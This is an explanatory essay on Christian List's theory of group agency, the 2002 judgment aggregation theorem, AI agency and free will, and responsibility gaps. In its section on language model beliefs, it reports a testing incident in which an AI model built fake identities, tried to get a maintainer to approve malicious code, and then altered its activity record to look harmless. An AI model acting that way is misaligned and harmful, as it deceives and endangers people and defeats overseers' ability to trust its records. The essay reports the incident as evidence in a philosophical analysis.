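# Christian List on group agency, artificial intelligence and responsibility

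## Christian List, the LSE Choice Group and the theory of group agents

Group agency is the idea that an organised collective, such as a company, a court or a state, can be an agent distinct from its members. The philosopher Christian List has worked on this idea for more than twenty years, mostly with Philip Pettit, and in 2021 he extended it to artificial intelligence. All of this work concerns whether something other than a human being can act and be responsible for its acts. People often talk as though it can, saying that a bank misled its customers or that a court changed its mind. List asks whether such statements are literally true and, if so, what follows for morality and law.

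List studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford, took a doctorate in politics there in 2001 and joined the London School of Economics (LSE) the year after. According to LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Christian List*, he was Professor of Philosophy and Political Science at LSE from 2007 to 2020, has held the chair of philosophy and decision theory in Munich since 2021, and kept a visiting professorship in London until 2024. He began working with Pettit in 2000, when he was still a doctoral student and spent several months at the Australian National University, where Pettit was based. There they wrote a paper on voting that contains List's proof of an impossibility theorem. Their book *Group Agency* followed in 2011. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarises the book's thesis as the claim that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and goals to groups, and that group agency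 nevertheless has individualistic foundations. The voting theorem is a large part of the argument that both can be true. In 2025 List published one paper on whether group agents have free will and another on whether AI systems can have it.

The LSE Choice Group was a natural setting for research of this kind. Its philosophers, political scientists and economists study rational decision-making by individuals and groups and apply the theory to economic, political and social questions. It holds seminars, open to anyone, on most Wednesday evenings in term. The group is based in the Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science (CPNSS), which Frigg, in *Spotlight on Research*, describes as an independent institute, founded in 1990, that works closely with LSE's philosophers. The centre also published the group's working papers. List led a project there with Franz Dietrich of the French research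 agency CNRS. LSE has called the project both *Reasons, Decisions, and Intentional Agency* and *Reasons, rationality and choice*. It started from the view that standard decision theory gives at most a simplified picture of how an individual decides, and it aimed to model the reasons behind a choice explicitly.

### What makes something an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an intentional agent as an entity that meets at least three conditions. It has states that represent how things are, which serve as beliefs, and states that encode how it would like things to be, which serve as desires or goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. His example is a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen.

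This definition is deliberately minimal. It does not require feelings, consciousness or any sense of right and wrong. Many animals meet it, and biologists who study animal behaviour routinely use game theory, which treats the animals as pursuing goals. *Group Agency* uses a robot as its motivating example of an agent. A moral agent must also be able to judge its options right or wrong and respond to those judgements, so someone can accept that a company is an intentional agent without accepting that it can be guilty of anything.

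List argues that we have a provisional justification for believing that certain organised collectives, such as companies, really are agents under the thin definition. Social scientists, he holds, cannot make sense of what these collectives do unless they treat them as agents. And if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has the property. He is answering the objection that talk of a company's beliefs and goals is a figure of speech, so that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for a statement about what its managers, board members or shareholders intend.

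The claim about social science rests on how social scientists work. Economists model a firm as a single actor with a single aim, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm fits the textbook picture of the self-interested rational agent better than any human does. Students of international relations model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. The step from using group agents in explanations to accepting that they exist applies a general principle in the philosophy of science. Physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without gravity and electromagnetic fields, so we take both to be real until better theories replace the ones we have.

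The argument covers only collectives whose behaviour we cannot explain without treating them as agents. The pedestrians on a street do not qualify, since asking what the crowd believes would not help anyone understand them. Neither do workers on strike or villagers who join forces to provide a public good, even though they coordinate, may share an intention, and bring something about together. List attributes the agency in these cases to the individuals. Joint action is often an ingredient of group agency but does not amount to it. A group can be an agent even if its members quarrel. A party deeply divided over its direction may still be one, as long as an observer needs to treat it as an agent to explain what it does overall.

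The fact that economists model firms as single actors does not prove that they have to. Someone who holds the shorthand view can accept every such model and reply that a patient observer could always replace "the firm believes" with some statement about what its directors believe. But this would work only if the firm's beliefs followed from the directors' beliefs in some straightforward way, and the obvious way is a majority vote on each question.

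### A decision that no director supports

List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that majority voting can go badly wrong here. Their example involves workers who own their company, but it also works in a boardroom. Three directors must decide whether to cut the dividend to pay for a guard against electrocution on the factory floor. They agree that the company should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and shareholders can bear the cut.

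| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the cut bearable? | Cut the dividend and buy the guard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Director 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Director 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 3 to 0 |

Each director rejects a different premise and so, reasoning correctly, rejects the purchase. Yet every premise passes, because the other two directors support it, and by the standard all three directors accept, the premises together require the purchase. The board rejects the purchase if it votes on it directly, which contradicts the premises it has just accepted. If it follows its votes on the premises instead, it buys the guard, which none of its members wants.

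Legal scholars had found the pattern first, in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge may doubt only that the contract was valid, another may doubt only that the defendant broke it, and the third may accept both. A majority then affirms each element, but a majority would also find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit's contribution was to see that the same problem can arise in any group that has to take positions on connected questions, even if the questions come up at different times. In their example, a political party votes in January to lower taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers the rest of the budget in September, those votes limit the positions it can consistently take.

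### The theorem of 2002

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would cure this. The theorem closes off a large class of such rules. It concerns judgment aggregation, that is, combining several people's yes-or-no judgements on connected questions into one set of group judgements. There are at least two members, and the agenda contains at least two separate propositions, P and Q, the compound "P and Q", and the denial of that compound. List and Pettit ask three things of the rule:

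- Universal domain: the rule must work for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided each member's own judgements are in good logical order.
- Anonymity: it must not matter who holds which view. If two members swap all their judgements, the group's judgements stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition must depend only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If the same people support two propositions, the group must treat the two alike.

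They also require the group's own judgements to be complete (for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts any proposition on the agenda that follows from what it accepts). The theorem is that no rule meets all of these demands.

The proof is short and can be shown with three people. Ann accepts P and accepts Q. Ben accepts P and rejects Q. Cara rejects P and accepts Q. Ben and Cara both accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters can count. P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it must also accept "both P and Q", which follows from P and Q and contradicts "not both". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both", because it has declined "not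 both". But "both" entails P, which it has also declined. For larger odd-numbered groups, List adds members in pairs that cancel out. For even-numbered groups, he arranges the votes so that "both" and "not both" have equal support, and the contradiction follows in fewer steps.

The result applies to far more than simple majority voting. Two-thirds rules and unanimity rules also satisfy the three conditions on procedure, so they too must sometimes fail to give a group a complete and logical set of views. If perfectly logical members like Ann, Ben and Cara cannot guarantee a logical group, real people, who are less logical, are unlikely to do better. The most contestable condition is systematicity, which List and Pettit concede is a strong demand, because it is unclear why a board should settle its conclusion by the same method as its premises.

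### How groups get by

Groups do hold fairly coherent views, so they must drop at least one of the demands. List and Pettit take each demand in turn and ask what happens when a group drops it.

A group could drop the requirement that its rule work for every combination of opinions and instead try to bring its members' opinions closer together, perhaps by discussion. The members need not agree, as long as they can be arranged in a line so that, on every proposition, all those in favour are on one side of all those against. If the number of members is odd, the majority view on every proposition then matches the view of the person in the middle, and since that person's views are consistent, so are the group's. The three directors cannot be arranged in such a line, and further discussion would not necessarily change that.

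Dropping anonymity means giving someone authority. If one director's judgements count as the board's, the board is as coherent as that director. Milder versions are common. List and Pettit observe, for example, that a company's directors implicitly have authority to keep the whole body from becoming incoherent, unless the shareholders revolt.

A group can also leave some questions open by endorsing a proposition only when a very large majority supports it. With k propositions on the agenda, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k rules out contradiction. The board has four questions, so it needs a majority of more than three quarters, which three directors can reach only by being unanimous. They would reject the purchase and have no collective view about the danger, the guard or the dividend. This is often no use to a body that must give reasons or act. List and Pettit describe a group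 that can only move on near-agreement as being "in a state of suspended animation". They are even more critical of groups that would tolerate contradictions or refuse to draw the consequences of what they accept, because such judgements could not guide action at all.

The remaining option is to relax systematicity. A group can decide that some questions come first, vote on those, and derive the rest by logic. The board does this when it follows its premises and buys the guard, as does a court that votes on contract and breach and derives liability. The drawback is that no proposition is inherently a premise. A director who is certain that the purchase would be a mistake may reason backwards and conclude that one of the premises must be false. But where members can agree on an order of priority, the method counts them all equally and still yields a group that acts on reasons.

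### Fixed by the members, question by question or not

The priority method also explains how a group can depend wholly on its members and yet have views that none of them shares. A second board might have three directors who all think the danger is slight, but agree that the guard would work and that shareholders could bear the cut. All three would oppose the purchase, as the first board's directors do. If both boards follow their premises, the first buys the guard and the second does not. Since the two sets of directors have the same opinions about the purchase, those opinions cannot decide the outcome.

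The directors' opinions on all the connected questions, taken together, decide the board's view on any one of them. Philosophers call this kind of relation supervenience: one set of facts fully fixes another, so the second cannot differ unless the first does. List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that a rational group's judgements supervene on its members' judgements "setwise" and not "proposition-wise". Given the rule, the board's views cannot change unless some director's views change, but knowing what the directors think about one question is not generally enough to know the board's view on it.

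The rule matters just as much, since the same three directors, with the same opinions, would not buy the guard if they voted on the purchase directly. The 2011 book accordingly states the thesis in terms of the members' "contributions", which have to include their going along with one procedure rather than another. The thesis doesn't need anything like Rousseau's general will, a force distinct from the citizens themselves. But anyone who treats talk about the board as shorthand for talk about its directors can no longer use the easy translation, because "the board judges the purchase right" cannot mean that the directors, or most of them, judge it right.

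### Do the members do all the work?

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, accepts every step of this argument but still denies that the board is an extra agent. She argues that List and Pettit mistake a convenient way of talking for a discovery about what exists. It may be shorter to speak of what a company wants than to list what thousands of employees want, but that practical advantage is not evidence of an additional being. She points out that the gas laws are simpler than statistical mechanics, yet reduce to it entirely. She prefers to speak of individuals who synchronise their intentions, and draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how early humans came to hunt together with a common goal and distinct roles. As for the theorem, she asks why we shouldn't simply say that a group has failed to form a coherent view when its members' votes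 do not add up to one.

*Group Agency* had met a related complaint soon after it appeared. *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, a 2012 article in *Episteme*, attacks the inference from the voting results to the claim that facts about groups are not readily reducible to, or predictable from, facts about individuals. In the boardroom example, anyone who knows the nine votes on the premises and the rule can work out in a few seconds that the board will buy the guard, without considering what the board believes.

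List and Pettit have a good answer to part of this. Statistical mechanics explains how a gas behaves, but nobody concludes that gases have no temperature. If reduction does not abolish temperature, it is hard to see why it should abolish group agents, and the principle List relies on requires only that our best explanations need the property. In their book, List and Pettit openly call their arguments about prediction epistemological, meaning that they concern what an observer can work out. In a passage that Spiegel quotes, they compare a group with a brain. We cannot in practice predict what a person will do from the firing of neurons, so we speak of the person's beliefs and aims, and we are in a similar position when we try to predict a large organisation from its members. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because we describe both members and groups in terms of belief and desire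 but never describe neurons that way. Spiegel replies that we have independent signs of a mind in people but not in groups.

She is right that the comparison proves nothing by itself. But the thin definition of an agent requires only representations, goals and action, not a mind in her sense. Whether a given organisation displays these steadily enough to be worth calling an agent is a factual question about that organisation. The example of nine votes is a poor guide to the answer, since the individual-level account looks easy only because the case is tiny.

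The facts may not always support List and Pettit, however, because directors also know the rule and can vote strategically. Suppose Director 1 thinks the danger serious but cares most about stopping the purchase. She need only vote "no" on the danger. That premise then fails by two to one, the purchase fails with it, and the board is on record as judging the danger slight when most of its members believe the opposite. An observer who explained the decision by the board's beliefs would miss the strategic vote that produced it. Moen (2024), in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, examines this kind of behaviour in legislatures, parties and constituent assemblies. He notes that List and Pettit conclude from aggregation problems that we need collective agents to explain what groups do, while political scientists who study such bodies with the tools of economics usually conclude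 from the same problems that groups are not rational decision-makers at all.

In their book, List and Pettit suggest two ways to discourage insincere voting: choosing a procedure under which members gain nothing by it, or encouraging an ethos in which colleagues think less of those who do it. Neither is easy to arrange. They could also reply, drawing on their own example of the party and its budget, that a tactical vote still goes on the record. The board that has declared the danger slight must make its next decision about safety consistent with that declaration or openly revoke it. If the board does so, the declaration continues to shape what the company does, whatever the directors privately think. Moen's description is better if the directors instead ignore the record and vote tactically each time. By this standard, a court that has to publish its reasons and follow its own precedents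 is a far stronger candidate for group agency than a party caucus that can ignore what it resolved a few months earlier.

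## Why List counts some AI systems as agents

List's definition of an intentional agent does not mention people, so in the fourth section of his 2021 paper he applies the same conditions to machines. A driverless car keeps track of the road, has a destination, and steers and brakes to get there, so it plausibly meets those conditions. Computer scientists already describe AI systems as agents. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that perceive their surroundings and act.

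In 2021, List thought that some of the weaker AI systems of the time might be advanced tools rather than agents, and he wrote that human-like AI was still elusive and might never arrive. But his later paper *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024, revised until August 2025) described AI with something like human flexibility as increasingly a reality, and gave chatbots as an example.

### Turing's game and Dennett's stance

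In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a computer could answer written messages so well that a human judge could not tell it from a person. List points out that less demanding versions are possible, such as asking whether a driverless car copes with complex traffic so much like a human driver that onlookers cannot tell the difference.

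For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, something is an intentional agent if we can explain and predict it well enough by treating it as having beliefs and goals, which he calls taking the intentional stance. This works for people and complex animals, and theorists of group agency hold that it works for companies, but we predict volcanoes better from physics. List expects this test and the imitation game to agree for the most part, since anything we can readily interpret as an agent should do well in a suitable version of the game, and vice versa.

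List reads Dennett as holding that being interpretable as an agent is all there is to being one. List disagrees, and treats interpretability only as good evidence that the entity has the representations, goals and capacity to act that his own definition requires. In the free will paper, he compares this kind of evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

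On List's view, evidence about a machine's internal states can show that it is not an agent. A system might pass every test and turn out to have no internal states that function as beliefs, just as someone might hold a licence and be unable to drive. There could also be an agent that nobody has yet managed to interpret. On Dennett's view, interpretability settles the matter, so nothing we find inside a machine can change the verdict as long as we can still predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent. Experiments on the insides of AI systems could therefore count against List's position in a way that Dennett's rules out.

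### Companies as a kind of AI

List also suggests, conversely, that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social hardware. He draws on Rohit Parikh, who coined the term "social software" for procedures and institutions, such as voting systems, that we can understand as computations carried out by a society. Parikh was not writing about group agents, but the idea applies to them. In the boardroom example, the input is the three directors' nine votes on the premises, the output is the decision to buy the guard, and people carry out the rule that produces one from the other.

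This rests on functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a state is a belief because of the job it does, whatever it is made of. If functionalism is right, agency can have at least three kinds of hardware: biological in humans and animals, electronic in robots and other AI systems, and social in companies and states. List expects technology to blur the boundaries between them. He also notes some more technical similarities between groups and AI systems, which he leaves for others to investigate. For instance, both combine inputs from different sources, and both must update their beliefs while staying consistent as a whole.

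List credits the parallel to two earlier writers. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum discussed legal personhood for AI in 1992, and the philosopher Migle Laukyte published papers in 2014 and 2017 that List calls the most extensive earlier treatment he knows.

Not everyone accepts the functionalist premise. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the enactivist school, which ties agency to the way living things organise themselves. Enactivists hold that an agent must maintain its own boundaries, have standards that arise from its need to keep existing, and actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings. Two enactivists, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude that current language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not agents. Fourie also reports an older objection to corporate agency from Velasquez, who holds that only a conscious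 mind literally has intentions and that we merely speak of a company "as if" it had them.

Velasquez's objection applies to machines without consciousness as much as to companies, so it challenges List's definition of agency rather than his parallel between the two. List leaves consciousness out of that definition so that we can investigate consciousness and agency separately. Someone who reserves the word "agent" for conscious or living things will not be persuaded, but will still need another way to explain what a company or a driverless car does.

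### Made of people or made by people

The parallel between groups and AI systems is limited in one important way, since human beings make up groups but only design and deploy AI systems. List and Pettit can cite their 2002 theorem against anyone who would reduce a group to its members. A referee of the 2021 paper objected that there is no comparable theorem against reducing AI systems to the people who design and deploy them.

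List concedes that he has no such theorem but argues that he does not need one. The theorem addresses a worry that arises only because a group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes. An AI system's attitudes do not supervene on anyone's; at most, human attitudes are among their causes. Parents do a lot to shape their children, but a grown child is still a separate agent. Some AI systems might even evolve in an artificial environment, with no human designer.

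List's reply succeeds against the objection as stated. If all of a company's engineers changed their minds about geography tonight, its chatbot would still give the same answers tomorrow. The same engineers, with the same opinions, could also have produced a different chatbot by training it on different text. The reply establishes that if a machine is an agent, its agency is not merely that of its makers. It leaves open whether the machine is an agent, because the state of a thermostat does not supervene on anyone's opinions either.

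A second possible reduction is from the machine's beliefs and goals to its own code. Here supervenience does hold, since two machines with exactly the same code, data and electrical states could not differ in their beliefs. List discusses this in the free will paper. We can describe a computer as electricity flowing through chips, as a series of logical operations, or as a program doing a job. Software engineers could not work without the higher-level descriptions, and the low-level one doesn't make them false.

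### Can a program have free will?

List uses "free will" to mean the ordinary capacity that a judge looks for when distinguishing a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. To have it, an entity must be an intentional agent, have alternative possibilities to choose from, and have causal control over what it does. To judge whether a system meets each condition, List asks whether our best explanations of its behaviour require that condition.

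List considers the objection that a language model lacks intentional agency because it is a "stochastic parrot", which produces statistically likely text and has no stable states behind it. He answers with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann. Training rewards a model only for predicting text, but representing the world accurately helps with prediction, so training may produce states that function as beliefs. They regard whether this has happened as a largely empirical question.

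When we explain an action by an agent's goals, we assume that the agent had alternative possibilities, evaluated them and chose one. For example, when investigators ask why a car drove through a junction rather than stopping, they already assume that it could have stopped.

Causal control requires that the agent would not have acted without the belief or goal meant to explain the action, and that with it the agent would also have acted in other, similar circumstances. When List raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" meets both conditions. The precise pattern of neurons firing in his brain fails the first, because he would still have raised his arm if the pattern had been slightly different. An AI system has causal control if its actions vary with its goals and representations rather than with the details of its code.

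List argues that a deterministic program can meet the second condition, even though its exact state fixes what it does next, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Many different states of the car's circuits amount to the same beliefs and goals, and some of these states may lead it to stop while others lead it to drive on. Both actions are therefore possible given only the car's beliefs and goals, and List holds that choice belongs at this level of description.

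This puts machines on the same footing as people, whose brains may be deterministic too. But having more than one possible outcome at the coarse level of description is not enough to make a system free, since a tossed coin has two and no one thinks it is free. Whether a machine is free therefore depends mostly on the other conditions, and on whether it has beliefs and goals at all.

List's treatment of simple machines shows how hard it is to draw the line. He denies free will to a chess computer because we can describe it without mentioning choice, as a rule that takes each position to the next. But the rule is "go to the position that scores best", and List admits in a footnote that this may bring the goal back in. He adds that a system too complex to explain in practice without goals has the same claim to free will as a person. This is in tension with his realism, since what we can explain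 in practice depends on our abilities as well as on the machine.

In a 2025 study summarised in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, the Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela applied List's conditions to two agents built on language models. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik is a fictitious assassin drone. Martela concludes that the only viable way to explain either is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this functional free will and does not claim that it involves consciousness. Voyager is the better evidence, because an author decides how an invented drone behaves. Even so, by List's own standard, a successful explanation of Voyager in terms of goals is only an indication that it has them.

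Two researchers at Sharif University of Technology object in a 2026 paper, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, that List has described only functional autonomy, not strong free will. They argue that strong free will requires an agent to be able to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, and that this requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt. They fear that List's use of "free will" will let developers say that the system made a decision instead of them.

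Part of this criticism does not apply to List. His critics accuse him of treating high-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal force, but his third condition requires that goals make a causal difference. He also says outright that free will is not enough for moral responsibility. Their point about the origin of goals is stronger. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that the people who operate AI agents still set most of their goals, and that the agents' freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. List's thin definition allows for this, as an employee who pursues a target set by her manager is still an agent. But the term "free will" then suggests more than such systems have.

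### Do language models have stable beliefs?

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested beliefs directly in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They used 12 open models released in 2024 and early 2025, which are well behind today's best, and statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. For each model they trained a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then measured the stability of each belief P as the share of other statements x, among those the model did not reject, for which the estimated probability of P given x stays above the model's threshold for belief.

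In the median model, the average belief about a city survived 88% of these pairings, compared with 71% for medicines and 74% for definitions. The researchers warn that the absolute figures depend on how stability is measured. The strength of a model's belief accounted for less than half of the variation in stability, so the measure also reflects something about how beliefs cohere.

They also matched beliefs that a model held about equally strongly, then challenged each belief three times as a disagreeing user might. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for the less stable beliefs moved more on average. The difference was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11 of them, and in one combination the less stable beliefs clearly moved less. Almost none of the probabilities were exactly coherent, but the typical correction needed was small, between 1.5 and 6.2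 percentage points.

These results suggest that the models have something like beliefs but hold them unevenly. An earlier experiment by an overlapping team is evidence against this. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) exposed 21 models to invented statements about unfamiliar things, and the models often retracted more than half of the beliefs under test. An entity that abandons its "beliefs" so easily hardly has a settled view to act on. A sceptic can add that a probe finds what researchers have trained it to find. Even if someone can read truth and falsehood off a network's activity, the network itself may not use this information when it answers, and List's definition requires an agent to act on its representations. The modest link between stability and behaviour in the 2026 experiment only partly answers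 this objection.

Neither experiment measured goals. An incident that Fourie recounts offers more striking evidence of them. While the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on cybersecurity, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered the record of its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. This was one incident, not a controlled study, and the testers supplied the goal. Still, the fake identities are hard to explain except as means to an end.

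The two kinds of evidence are compatible if the agent is the whole system working on a task, rather than the model itself. List similarly ascribes free will to the running system, not to the computer. In reply to the objection that chatbots act only when prompted, he compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. On this view, a model's consistency across conversations matters less than whether it keeps its aim and its picture of the situation until the task is done.

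### Groups with artificial members

If AI systems can be agents, they can also be members of group agents. The 2002 theorem applies unchanged to such groups, because it represents each member only as a consistent set of yes-or-no judgements. A board that replaced its three directors with three language models could face the same conflict between its premises and its conclusion. If the three were copies of one model, they might seldom disagree, but then there would be little reason to distinguish the board's view from the model's.

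Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a formal test for when several agents amount to one. The test is whether a simpler causal model with a single rational decision-maker faithfully captures what the detailed model of many agents predicts. Their example is a common machine learning design that pairs an "actor" with a "critic". The critic tries only to predict rewards accurately, and the actor picks whatever the critic rates highest. Neither aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like one agent that does. Anything counts as rational if we suppose it is indifferent to every outcome, so they exclude trivial cases by requiring that an agent change its behaviour in response to changes in how the rest of the system works. Because the test is behavioural, List would presumably count passing it as evidence of group agency but not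 as proof.

Groups of language models behave differently from their members. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), researchers gave six models moral dilemmas, first alone and then in discussions of two or three. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person for the greater good, all six found the harm more acceptable in a group. This isn't necessarily group agency in List and Pettit's sense, because discussion may have changed each member's view, and the group's view would then still match its members' views on each question.

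Mixed groups of humans and machines are likely to matter sooner in practice. In July 2025, the Institute for Ethics in AI held a workshop in Oxford, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), on two themes: mixed groups and the analogy between AI and groups. The philosopher Kendy Hess, who has argued that companies act freely, gave a keynote, "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology". David Storrs-Fox of Oxford spoke on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy.

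In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents work as engineers, managers and inspectors. He argues that the human employees of such a company may not be a group agent on their own. He compares them to a company's left-handed employees, who are not a group agent because they have no goals or coordination apart from the company's. Often the mixed group will be the only group agent. It can understand right and wrong through its human members, as an ordinary company does, but Storrs-Fox thinks it is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply that understanding to the act. If the humans have no suitable part in bringing the act about, it may be unjust to blame the company for it, even though the company is an agent.

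## Who answers when no human is fully to blame

A company or a machine can be an agent without being responsible for anything, just as an animal can. List's case for holding some companies and machines responsible starts from harms for which the people involved do not seem to bear enough blame, even taken together.

### A ferry and a learning machine

List takes his main example from Pettit. In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very poor safety standards. One commentator described the whole company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Yet nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm, because the law focused on individual liability and the sloppiness belonged to the organisation. In *Group Responsibility* (2019),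 List remarks that the law in effect treated the deaths as a natural disaster or bad luck.

He thinks this is a mistake because a ferry company, unlike a storm, is an agent. He adapts a definition of a responsibility gap from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which relies on the idea of a "merely minimal agent", something that can act but that we do not treat as responsible. A gap occurs when such an agent does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, although a normal human being who did the same thing would be. Someone who had run a ferry line that carelessly on their own, for example, would have been to blame for the deaths. The definition also covers harm done by animals, and List grants that not every gap is equally worrying.

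Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create gaps of this kind. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But if the machine learns while it operates, Matthias held, neither can predict its behaviour even in principle, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

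List accepts that AI can produce responsibility gaps, but does not think unpredictability alone excuses anyone. The owner of a dangerous dog cannot predict whom it will bite, and we still blame her for letting it loose. The harder case for List is when the developers, owners, operators and regulators were all careful and the system still did harm.

### How people come to share the blame

The obvious objection is that people run every company and build every machine, so people must be responsible for whatever these do. List replies that contributing to an outcome is not enough. A clerk who unwittingly passes on a false figure helps to cause a company's fraud but is not to blame for it. On his account, a person answers for what a group or an AI system does only through one of three roles:

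- Enacting: carrying out the act knowingly, willingly and without coercion, as a manager or as the operator of a system.
- Authorising: permitting it, for instance as a director, owner or regulator.
- Designing: setting up the organisation or building the system.

What each person did and could have known limits their share of the blame. Suppose a ferry line's crew skip a check they have never seen anyone perform, a manager leaves the procedure vague, and the directors never ask about it. Each fault is minor, and the blame for all of them may add up to less than we would assign to one person who knew everything and did nothing. A board can even act on a judgement that none of its directors shares. People can be further still from what an AI system does, because it may run for long periods with little human input.

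List claims only that the human shares of responsibility are not guaranteed to be large enough. He judges the shortfall by intuition, comparing those shares with the responsibility we would assign to a single person, and this comparison can mislead. Two people who plan a murder together can each be fully responsible for it, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. Similarly, several people might each be fully to blame for harm caused by an AI system. Anyone who takes this view will want to examine the directors' part much more closely before concluding that the ferry disaster left a responsibility gap.

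People also have a motive to make their own share of the blame look small. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this by having participants watch ten die rolls and paying them between one and six cents for each, depending on the number reported. In the first study, of 597 people, about 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to state exactly what the program should report for each roll, about 50% when they chose example data to train it on, and about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results.

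Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which may exaggerate the last drop. But people clearly tended to ask for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out. By List's standard there is no responsibility gap here, because someone who turns the dial to profit, knowing what will follow, has played the enacting role and is fully responsible. The dial offers deniability, which an observer who sees only the false reports could easily mistake for a gap.

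### Is a gap real, and is it bad?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap to fill. As Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, there is no gap if we can trace responsibility for the machine's act to some human being. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, the demand that somebody be to blame is misplaced.

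List concedes part of this. He imagines a freak accident in a town centre, where an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians causes a stampede even though the pedestrians, the police and the local government did nothing wrong. Calling this a responsibility gap would arguably be a misnomer, since there is no responsibility to assign. He admits that someone who thinks only human beings can be responsible could say the same about the ferry, if no individual did wrong. So whether the ferry case is like the stampede depends on whether a company can itself do wrong, and we cannot settle that by examining the disaster.

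Others accept that gaps may exist but doubt that they matter much. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they matter. Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps in tragic choices, such as when a doctor has time to save only one of two patients. Whatever the doctor does, she fails someone and has to live with that. Letting a colleague decide would only move this burden to someone else. A machine could remove some of it, but only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the choice in the way the doctor would have been.

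Danaher claims only that this is sometimes a good trade-off. It would not have been one on the ferry, because the company faced no tragic choice and could have run safer ships. Even in a hospital, somebody chooses the machine and the rule it follows, so the designing and authorising roles remain.

Danaher describes a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that distinguishes five gaps in responsibility. After an accident, there may be nobody to explain publicly what happened, nobody to blame, or nobody to pay. Before one, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent harm, or nobody inclined to take responsibility for what the machine does. The differences matter because lawmakers can decide who pays without showing that anybody deserves blame. If List wants to fill the gap in blame by blaming the machine, he has to show that the machine is a suitable target.

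### What it takes to be responsible

List is clear that this does not follow from the gap alone. If a hurricane does enormous damage and few people are at fault, it does not follow that the hurricane is responsible. The same is true of a simple robot or an animal, even though these are minimal agents. In a note to *Group Responsibility*, List credits Hein Duijf with the point that we could instead address a gap by revising our standards for individuals, for instance by expecting more of a ferry company's directors.

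List therefore asks what any entity must be like to be fit to be held responsible. Following his work with Pettit, he sets three conditions and assumes that together they are enough:

- Moral agency: it can judge its choices right or wrong and respond appropriately.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it has the control required to choose between its options.

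A dog fails the first requirement. A person trapped in an environment that keeps vital information from her fails the second, and someone whose psychological condition takes away control of her actions fails the third. A normal adult usually meets all three.

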